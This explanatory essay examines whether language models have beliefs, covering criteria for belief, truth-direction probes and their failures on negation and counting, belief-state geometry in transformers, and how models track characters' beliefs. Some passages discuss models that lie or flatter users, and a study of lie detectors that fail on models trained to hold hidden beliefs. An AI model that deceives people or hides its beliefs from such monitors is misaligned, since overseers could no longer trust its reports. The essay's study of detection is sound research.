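Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The conditions apply to a candidate representation together with a way of reading it, such as a probe.

Accuracy requires that most propositions the probe classifies as believed are true, on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth. This matters because beliefs should help explain why the model does well. If its representation of truth is usually wrong and this doesn't affect its performance, there is little point in calling the representation a belief.

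This is also how we would start to interpret someone who speaks an unfamiliar language. We would assume they are right about whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, but we wouldn't assume this about monetary policy. For a model, we can test the probe on settled facts.

But other properties also correlate with truth on settled facts. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting whether a claim is both true and easy to check online, or whether scientists accept it. Early truth probes learned a property that correlated with truth in their training examples, and they failed when researchers added negations.

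### Coherence

The representation should also be logically consistent, or obey the rules of probability if it comes in degrees. The method used to read it should give the same result when a sentence is rephrased, and should also work on combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without this consistency, it would be hard to say what the model believes.

We can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

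We can also check the credences implied by a model's answers. Hofweber and colleagues ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, then of all the ways of saying no. Ignoring other replies, they define

$$\text{credence in } p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose that for "Paris is in France" the probabilities are 0.60 for yes and 0.20 for no, which gives a credence of 0.75. If the credence in "Paris is not in France" is 0.40, the two credences add up to 1.15 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. This method wouldn't work for a model that lies, which is one reason to look for an internal measure as well.

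A model's representation of what is true in a consistent fictional world could also pass a test of coherence, even if the model believes none of the story.

Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as another example, but a full test of coherence should sometimes rule this out. Suppose one person believes both $p$ and $q$, another believes only $p$, and a third believes only $q$. Most of them believe $p$ and most believe $q$, but only one believes "$p$ and $q$". A test that covered only facts nearly everyone accepts could easily miss this difference.

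### Uniformity

Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects. A direction in activation space would fail this requirement if it pointed towards truth for cities but towards falsehood for numbers. To test for uniformity, we could train a probe on sentences about cities, then use it on sentences about plants.

This condition mainly helps the researcher, because if a probe works on many subjects where we know the answers, we can trust it more where we don't. But a direction for "is accepted by most people" might also work equally well across cities, plants and numbers. It would track what the model takes public opinion to be, which could be quite different from what the model believes.

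### Use

Finally, the model should use the representation as a belief, combining it with other information to decide what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imagined model that advises someone who is going out in the rain and doesn't want to get wet. Given the choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, the model recommends the umbrella because the umbrella will keep the person dry.

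A researcher then takes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes them along the candidate direction, from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives some temporary protection, this is evidence that the model was using the direction to represent truth, since the choice makes sense for someone who thinks umbrellas don't work. If the model recommends the apple instead, the edit might just have disrupted its reasoning.

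Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If we change the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". But the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the truth, but they would say different things.

A representation of what the user believes could pass a simple test of whether the model uses it, because changing that representation would change the answers of a model that flatters users by agreeing with them. To distinguish it from the model's own belief, we could tell the model that the user has changed their mind. The representation of the user's belief should then change, while the model's own belief should stay the same unless the user has given it a good reason to change.

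A direction that represents popular opinion might meet all four conditions well enough to mislead a researcher. It would mostly be accurate about settled facts, coherent where people agree, and uniform across subjects, and a model might use it to give answers that people like. Common misconceptions would be a better test. If most people believe a false claim, and the model's behavior elsewhere shows that it has the correct information, the claim should register as true on a direction for popular opinion but false on one for the model's own beliefs.

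### False, scattered and changing beliefs

The accuracy requirement seems to rule out beliefs in a model that is systematically wrong. But developers could fill a model's training data with falsehoods, and it might then be reasonable for the model to believe them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that one could require reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, and that this might be better for models trained on specially made data, but they point out that reasonableness is much harder to test.

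They also require accuracy only on selected subjects. Once a probe works on those subjects, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs on others. This reply to the objection depends on uniformity, because it works only if the model represents its false beliefs in the same way as its true ones. Researchers can also ask about belief depth, which is how far a falsehood learned in training affects the model's other answers.

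One objection to requiring uniformity is that a model might not represent truth in a format convenient for us. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that uniformity is a practical requirement. A model could track the truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of truth. They add that better tools might reveal uniformity that current probes miss. For example, a method might read complicated sentences at later layers than simple ones but still work on every subject.

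Uniformity, though, is more plausible as a condition for finding beliefs than for having them. It would be strange if a model acquired beliefs because somebody invented a better probe, and we wouldn't say that a person has no beliefs because a brain scanner has to read geography and arithmetic in different ways.

The four conditions also apply only at a single time, though we expect a person's beliefs to stay fairly stable and to change sensibly when new evidence arrives. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this out, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it, and partly because probing methods weren't yet advanced enough to test it.

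A test at a single time would not distinguish two beliefs that give the same estimate but respond differently to new evidence. Suppose one model has seen a coin land heads 7 times in 10, another has seen 700 heads in 1,000, and both estimate the chance of heads from the proportion so far. Both estimates are 0.7. After three more tails, the first estimate should fall to 7/13, or about 0.54, while the second should be 700/1,003, which is still about 0.7.

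*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates what a model reports from what it does next and how it revises. In smaller models, telling the model a rate affected only its reports, while showing it a record affected only its later behaviour. The two measures came closer together in larger models. So at least in smaller models, a probe trained to match what the model says may not predict how it will respond to evidence.

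Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability in what language models say perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to achieve it. The two replies lead to different tests, because if the second is right, a probe should find the same belief behind conflicting answers.

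### Looking inside when there is plenty of behaviour

Interpretationists would object that belief doesn't require any particular inner state, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require one. They recommended looking inside language models in 2024 because they thought the models' behaviour was too limited for the usual methods of identifying beliefs. In their view, the models produced text but did no long-term planning and had no clear preferences.

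With people, economists can use payments to encourage honest reports. Suppose someone states a credence of $x$ and receives $1 - (1 - x)^2$ dollars if the proposition is true and $1 - x^2$ if it is false. If their real credence is $q$, they expect to receive

$$1 - q(1 - x)^2 - (1 - q)x^2$$

This is highest when $x = q$, so someone who wants the most money on average should tell the truth. A language model can't receive the money and might not want it.

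Goldstein and Levinstein questioned the premise that models show little behaviour. They replied that people do a great deal through text alone, and that Google's PaLM-E could already direct a robot to pick up a bag of crisps. They also cited experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early ChatGPT model tended to make higher offers after it had played the responding role.

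The premise is much weaker now that models work as agents, taking many actions to complete a task. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief that require increasingly more of a system's inner structure, and finds that almost all of them suggest such agents can have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder have also shown that one inferred credence can predict many of a strong model's decisions, even when the model doesn't take a long series of actions.

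An agent's actions can provide evidence about its beliefs that its statements don't. Suppose we ask an agent to free up disk space without losing data. If it believes that a folder has a backup, it can delete the folder, but otherwise it should make a copy first.

We can't tell from one deletion what the agent believes, because it might not care about losing data. We could vary the task to find out, for example by making the data more valuable or offering the agent a quick way to check for a backup. But if the agent has a reason to hide what it believes, its behaviour may mislead us no matter how much of it we observe.

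Looking inside is still useful in that case, and with an agent we can test more thoroughly how a state is used than we could in the umbrella example. We could find the state that seems to represent "this folder has a backup" and change it from true to false. If that state is the agent's belief, the agent should then copy the folder before deleting it, allow more time for the job, and leave the backup out of its plan for recovering lost files. If the agent writes that there is no backup but deletes the folder anyway, the edit has probably changed what it says without changing its belief.

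## The search for a direction that represents truth

To change a model's belief that a folder has a backup, a researcher first has to find what marks a proposition as true in the model's activations. The usual candidate is a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. If a single direction separated them on every topic, researchers could use it to read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't know.

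### Averages of true and false statements

The search starts with a collection of statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The researcher runs the model on each statement and records the activations at one layer, usually at the full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence. The simplest method is to average the activations for the true statements, $\mu^+$, and for the false ones, $\mu^-$, and take the difference:

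$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

A new statement with activations $h$ gets the score $\theta \cdot h$, and counts as true if its score is above the midpoint between the two averages.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, −2) for false ones. Then $\theta$ is (2, 4) and the midpoint score is 0. If "Cairo is in Egypt" has activations (0.9, 1.7), it scores 1.8 + 6.8 = 8.6, which is above 0, so we classify it as true.

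Fitting a linear probe instead often gives a slightly different direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains that if another feature's direction overlaps with the one for truth, a fitted probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. This helps the probe classify its training data, but it no longer points in the direction the model uses for truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means classified statements about as accurately as fitted probes, and changed the model's answers more when used to intervene on its activations.

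### Looking for truth without labels

Both methods need someone to label statements as true or false. This is a problem if we want to learn what a model knows about questions people can't answer, or if the labels contain common mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method intended to work without labels, using the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

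Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true. They also end in different words, so the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training adjusts the probe to reduce

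$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

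The probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on that model did not fall, which is some evidence that the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to output.

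A probe that gets every answer backwards can also have a loss of zero, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy. A more serious problem is that other properties can also belong to exactly one member of each pair. If every prompt mentions which answer the user prefers, a probe that detects the user's preferred answer can also reach a loss of zero. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but that the method may then find something other than knowledge.

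### The word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labelled statements, and their probes failed in a simpler way. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained small neural networks on activations from OPT and Llama 2, two models with about seven billion weights each. They trained each probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. The results were impressive, but the statements included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even if the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

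The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number represents whether the statement is true, and the second represents whether the city and the country go together. The two always agree in plain statements, but they always disagree in statements with "not".

| Statement | Activations | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
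| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The direction (2, 4), which came from plain statements, misclassifies both negated statements. Averaging over all four statements cancels the second number, so the difference of means becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly. Training on both a statement and its negation is therefore useful, even though they are about the same fact.

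Real models seem to contain two directions related to truth. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described a plane with one direction for truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence is negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe could separate true from false plain statements almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10 per cent. They were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and after that the general direction accounted for more. So the plane may be a stage in the model's processing of a sentence rather than its final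 representation of truth.

How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the model's ability. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, on five in the 70-billion-weight version and on all six in that model's instruction-trained form. Four different kinds of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes.

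This is probably part of the explanation, but a threshold of 0.5 is low. Bao and colleagues also took their activations for Llama 3.1 8B from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have given better results.

### Is it truth or wording?

A probe could also be detecting how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements, which can be false but likely. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89, so a probe that detected probable text would have misclassified most of them.

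*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a different shortcut by training a classifier on only the words of the statements, not the activations. The classifier was trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish words. It scored 0.50, which is chance, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 in the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. Those probes must have used something beyond surface wording.

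The results were worse for number comparisons. When the classifier was trained on statements like "x is larger than y" and tested on statements like "x is smaller than y", it got every one wrong, presumably because it had learned that true statements begin with large numbers. The probe for the 13-billion-weight model was right only 7 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what we would expect from the wording. The probe for the larger model was right 55 per cent of the time.

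### Making a model treat a falsehood as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. To find where in the prompt to intervene, they first gave the model two labelled examples and asked it to label a third statement, the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. Then they patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. Patching had a large effect on the answer at three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already determine the output word. The activations at the end of the statement were therefore the best candidates for representing whether it is true.

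Shifting these activations along the truth direction made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The researchers had learned the direction from statements alone, without asking the models whether they were true, so it is less likely to be a direction for printing the word "TRUE".

It is still a narrow test, because the model only labels statements. A belief that Chicago is in Canada should also affect which currency the model tells a visitor to take, and labeling can't show whether it does. A model also may not represent truth in the same way when nobody asks about it. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question of whether they were correct. For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were almost at right angles in some layers, although different wordings of the question gave similar directions. One possible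 explanation is that the question makes the model judge the statement when it otherwise wouldn't. If so, it is unclear which direction a researcher looking for beliefs should use.

### From single facts to counting

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether a direction learned on easy statements works on harder ones about the same subject. The easy statements gave the country of one city. The harder ones gave the number of cities in a list that are in a particular country, such as "Exactly two of these are in France: Athens, Paris, Munich, Lyon, Beijing."

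At layer 25, a direction learned from single facts worked well on negations, on pairs of facts joined by "and", and on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city without really counting. On lists of five cities, transfer fell to about chance. A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the direction learned from the two-city lists missed most of it.

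Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities, which is surprisingly good for such a different subject. But it did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still with three. The model may have been unable to compute the answers, since even probes trained on the hardest sums did poorly. The length of a statement could also affect the activations. The study covered only models with up to nine billion weights.

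Models' ignorance of the facts may also explain some other failures of transfer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single direction with a full linear probe in fourteen small models. The more facts a model was unable to produce, the more the single direction missed. The paper also found a separate direction for each category of fact, and the angles between these directions followed a similar pattern in every model. If that pattern holds up, researchers might be able to predict the direction for a new category instead of searching for it. Models would then represent truth in a regular way, though a more complicated one than a single direction.

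Other studies disagree about how much superficial changes to a statement affect truth probes. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), the probes depend on new statements resembling the ones they were trained on. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that, for medical questions, switching between formal and informal language left the direction largely intact, but negation and a change of question set did not.

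Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in a model's own answers from its activations at the words of the answer. The probes transferred between tasks that need the same skill, but not between tasks that need different skills, and Orgad and colleagues concluded that there may be no universal feature for truthfulness.

### Hidden states compared with answers

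A truth direction is most useful for revealing what a model believes when the model's output differs from that belief. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for this difference in multiple-choice tests. For each test, they used fifty questions to calculate the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. They used this average as the direction, and for each new question they chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along it.

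In five models with one to eight billion weights, choosing answers by this direction worked better on science questions and on TruthfulQA than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 28.7 to 80.4 per cent. This gap could mean that the activations contain knowledge that the model's answers leave out. But the probability of an answer depends on its phrasing as well as on whether the model represents it as correct, so the model might have scored higher if the questions had been asked differently. The direction was also derived from other TruthfulQA questions, so it may partly have detected how that test's correct answers are written.

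The advantage disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question. This gave 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's ordinary answers. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the result to the change of format, since they had derived the direction from short multiple-choice answers.

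They also found that the directions from the science, school biology and TruthfulQA tests were nearly at right angles to one another in most of the models. Even so, in two of the three smallest models, the direction from science questions raised accuracy on biology by about 20 percentage points. The same direction added only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA in the three models, while one learned from TruthfulQA itself added 38 to 45. Resisting a popular misconception may therefore involve something different from recalling a fact.

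Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on models that had a reason to hide something, unlike an honest model answering exam questions. The first test used 31 models with between two billion and a trillion weights. When a prompt told them to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Cooney then used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which showed up in their written reasoning and affected their behaviour on new tasks. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers counted equally. This judge had an advantage, because the beliefs had been chosen partly for being visible in the written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

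### Whether a belief survives other beliefs

Most of these studies score one statement at a time. A model could give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses this example to introduce a measure of how well a belief holds up alongside everything else the model treats as possible.

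They begin with a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. Let $X$ be the other statements that it doesn't classify as false, and let $t$ be the lowest probability of truth among those it classifies as true. The stability of a belief $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X}$$

$\Pr(P \mid x)$ is estimated by running the model on "Given $x$, $P$" and applying a probe trained on sentences of that form. If $X$ contains four statements, and only "Oslo is in Sweden" lowers the probability of the Norway claim below the threshold, the claim's stability is 3/4, or 0.75.

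In twelve models with 3 to 72 billion weights, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probability of a belief alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 per cent). Stability therefore helps predict behaviour even among beliefs with similar probabilities, although this count doesn't measure how large the difference was.

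Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for $P$, $x$ and "Given $x$, $P$" were consistent. They rarely matched exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make them consistent was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. Some of this consistency may come from the probe, because its training labels followed a logic for conditional sentences. This result is therefore weaker evidence about the models than the result on conversations.

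### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Truth directions clearly meet the accuracy condition on simple facts that a model has learned, and the controls for wording and random weights make it hard to dismiss this as an artefact of the probe. Bao and colleagues, for example, got a perfect AUROC from Llama 3.1 8B on statements about animals, and between 0.50 and 0.58 after randomising its weights. But on such facts, what is true, what people accept and what the model believes are nearly always the same. The probes did badly on Cooney's hidden beliefs, where these differ.

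Coherence has improved the most since 2023. Early probes failed on negated statements, but negation is much less of a problem in stronger models and later layers. Probes usually handle "and" better than "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements worked on statements joined by either word, but less well on "or" for three of the six topics.

The evidence that models use a truth direction is encouraging but covers little of what beliefs do. Interventions on the direction can change whether a model judges a statement true, and stability helps predict how much a model will concede in an argument. Neither finding shows that the same direction guides a model's plans or advice.

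Uniformity fails most clearly. The best evidence is the counting experiment, where the direction from the easier statements hardly worked, even though the subject stayed the same and the activations contained at least some of the answer. This counts against a single truth direction more than against belief, since a model could represent truth in several ways. But a researcher who has found a direction that works for "Paris is in France" can't rely on it to show whether the model believes that exactly two of five cities are in France.

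## How models represent a situation they are reading about

Truth probes mostly test facts that a model learned in training. But a model also has to track things it can learn only from the text it is reading, such as who is speaking or which character has the key. The text often doesn't state these things outright, so the model has to infer them and revise its guess as it reads. For simple artificial texts, we can calculate the guess an ideal reader would make at every point and compare it with a network's activations.

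### One update

Suppose a machine with two hidden states, A and B, prints a string of 1s and 0s. It prints "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. This is a hidden Markov process, meaning the next state depends only on the current one and an observer sees only the symbols. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows these rules assigns to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far.

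At the start, A and B are equally likely. The probability of a "1" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and state A accounts for 0.40 of this. If the machine prints "1", the probability that it was in A is 0.40/0.55 = 0.727. It may then switch, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The next symbol will be "1" with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.64.

The order of the symbols matters too. After "01", the probability of A is 0.505, but after "10" it is only 0.404, because the latest symbol is the best clue to the current state.

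We can write the whole update as one formula. Let $\eta$ be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table of the probabilities that the machine prints $x$ and moves from one state to another. Then

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.03 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator just adds up the entries of the numerator. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.682, 0.318).

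### A fractal in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers that had learned only to predict the next symbol. One of their data-generating processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state is three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty.

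If we plot the belief states for every possible sequence, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This happens because each new symbol applies the same update to a pattern that earlier updates shaped. The researchers could calculate the fractal from the process alone, so it was a demanding prediction about the network.

The network had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The researchers recorded the final activations $a$ for each sequence and fitted a linear map to the correct belief states $b$:

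$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The map recovered the fractal in fine detail. A map with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce a fractal from any activations, so the researchers also fitted one after pairing the activations with belief states from the wrong sequences. That map put every point near the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the correctly paired data still worked on the other 80 per cent. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

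### Same next symbol, different future

There is a less interesting explanation for the Mess3 result. In the two-state machine, the probability of a "1" is 0.3 plus half the probability of A, so the network's prediction determines the belief state. The same is true of Mess3, so a network that predicts well must output something equivalent to the belief state.

Two observers can make the same prediction about the next symbol in a sequence but different predictions about later ones. Consider a process that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that a random bit comes next, so gives the next symbol a 50 per cent chance of being 1. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit, and also gives the next symbol a 50 per cent chance of being 1. But after "01" the symbol after next is always 0, whereas after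 "10", if the next symbol is 0, the one after it is always 1. An observer who remembered only the 50 per cent prediction couldn't make these later predictions.

A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so it is less obvious that it needs to store such differences. To test whether it stores them, Shai and colleagues used a process that prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's versions of them, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. So the network was storing information that it didn't need for predicting the next symbol.

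The researchers found the whole pattern only when they combined the activations from all the layers, perhaps because the last layer has to contain just the information for the next prediction. They didn't intervene on the activations, so the experiment shows that the network represents belief states but not that it uses them to calculate the next ones.

### From toy processes to ordinary text

These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Ordinary text involves many unknowns at once, and a belief state covering every combination of them would need far more numbers than a residual stream contains.

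A network can track several unknowns by keeping a separate belief state for each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, whose outputs were merged into a single symbol. Tracking every combination takes 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The main networks had only 120 dimensions, too few to track every combination, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

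The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. The observer can't tell whether a given symbol is informative about all five unknowns or none of them. This links the unknowns, so keeping a separate belief state for each one loses some information. The networks still learned separate belief states first. When there was a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better.

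In two 2025 papers, Riechers, Shai and their coauthors began to explain how networks produce these patterns. Three papers from 2026 study settings closer to real language models.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, on lists of random numbers from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve's average and spread. As the average varied, the model's activations moved along a curved path. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted average followed quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

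Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 could bring the predicted average to 500, but it made the spread much too wide. Steering along the curved path kept the spread close to its original value. So a researcher who steers in a straight line could change how certain a model is as well as what it expects.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known process inside readable English. Gemma 2 2B wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it with one of eight unrelated features. At each token, the feature stayed the same with probability 0.95 or changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on this text alone. A linear map from its activations explained 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities.

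Much of that score came from recognising the features. A second model was trained on text in which any feature could follow any other, and its activations explained 41 per cent of the variation on the same test documents. Only the remaining 8 points came from knowing which feature tends to follow which. Consistent with this, the two models did equally well on the opening stretch of each document, before the feature first changed.

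In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B, without knowing what the hidden states might be. The search found 13 groups of features whose activations seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In a real belief state, a point's position in the whole shape should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

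Levinson then steered the model with the groups whose corners had a recognisable enough meaning, which included only one of these five. That group seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Its steering score of 0.419 was the highest, but not far above the best random group's 0.358. It passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one possibility dominates, and failed on mixtures, where a belief state should be most useful. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

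There is good evidence that an existing language model tracks a belief state over lists of numbers. For ordinary text, researchers have shown this only in a small model with a planted process, and the evidence from large models is weak.

### Tracking what characters know

Readers also have to keep track of what characters believe. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies this with very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. A model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

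The three models they analysed, which had 14 to 405 billion weights, answered 88 to 97 per cent of such questions correctly. Most smaller models did much worse. The researchers proposed that the models use the following algorithm:

1. Label each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "beer", store copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle next to the label for the beer.
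3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copy their labels to the end of the prompt.
4. Find the drink stored with the same two labels, and fetch its label, "first drink".
5. Find the drink with the label "first drink", and fetch the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later. The other, the pointer, goes where that information is needed. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses, gives a high score to the one that matches, and copies the information stored there. This is a sensible way to read a story, since the question doesn't appear until the end.

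The researchers tested the algorithm with interchange interventions in Llama 3 70B, using 80 pairs of stories. Suppose the question in the first story is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. If we patch the activations at the end of the prompt from the second story into the first, the algorithm predicts one of two results, depending on the layer.

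After layer 56, the model should already have fetched the word, so the answer should change to "tea", and it did in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the activations should contain only the label "first drink". The model should then look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both questions. It consistently did so. This result is hard to explain if the model simply copies the names of drinks.

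The algorithm also predicts when an intervention should fail. If we change the labels at the names and containers in the story, the pointers and addresses should both change, so they still match and the answer stays the same. To change the answer, we also have to hold the activations at the drinks fixed, so that the old addresses no longer match the new pointers. The results agreed with both predictions.

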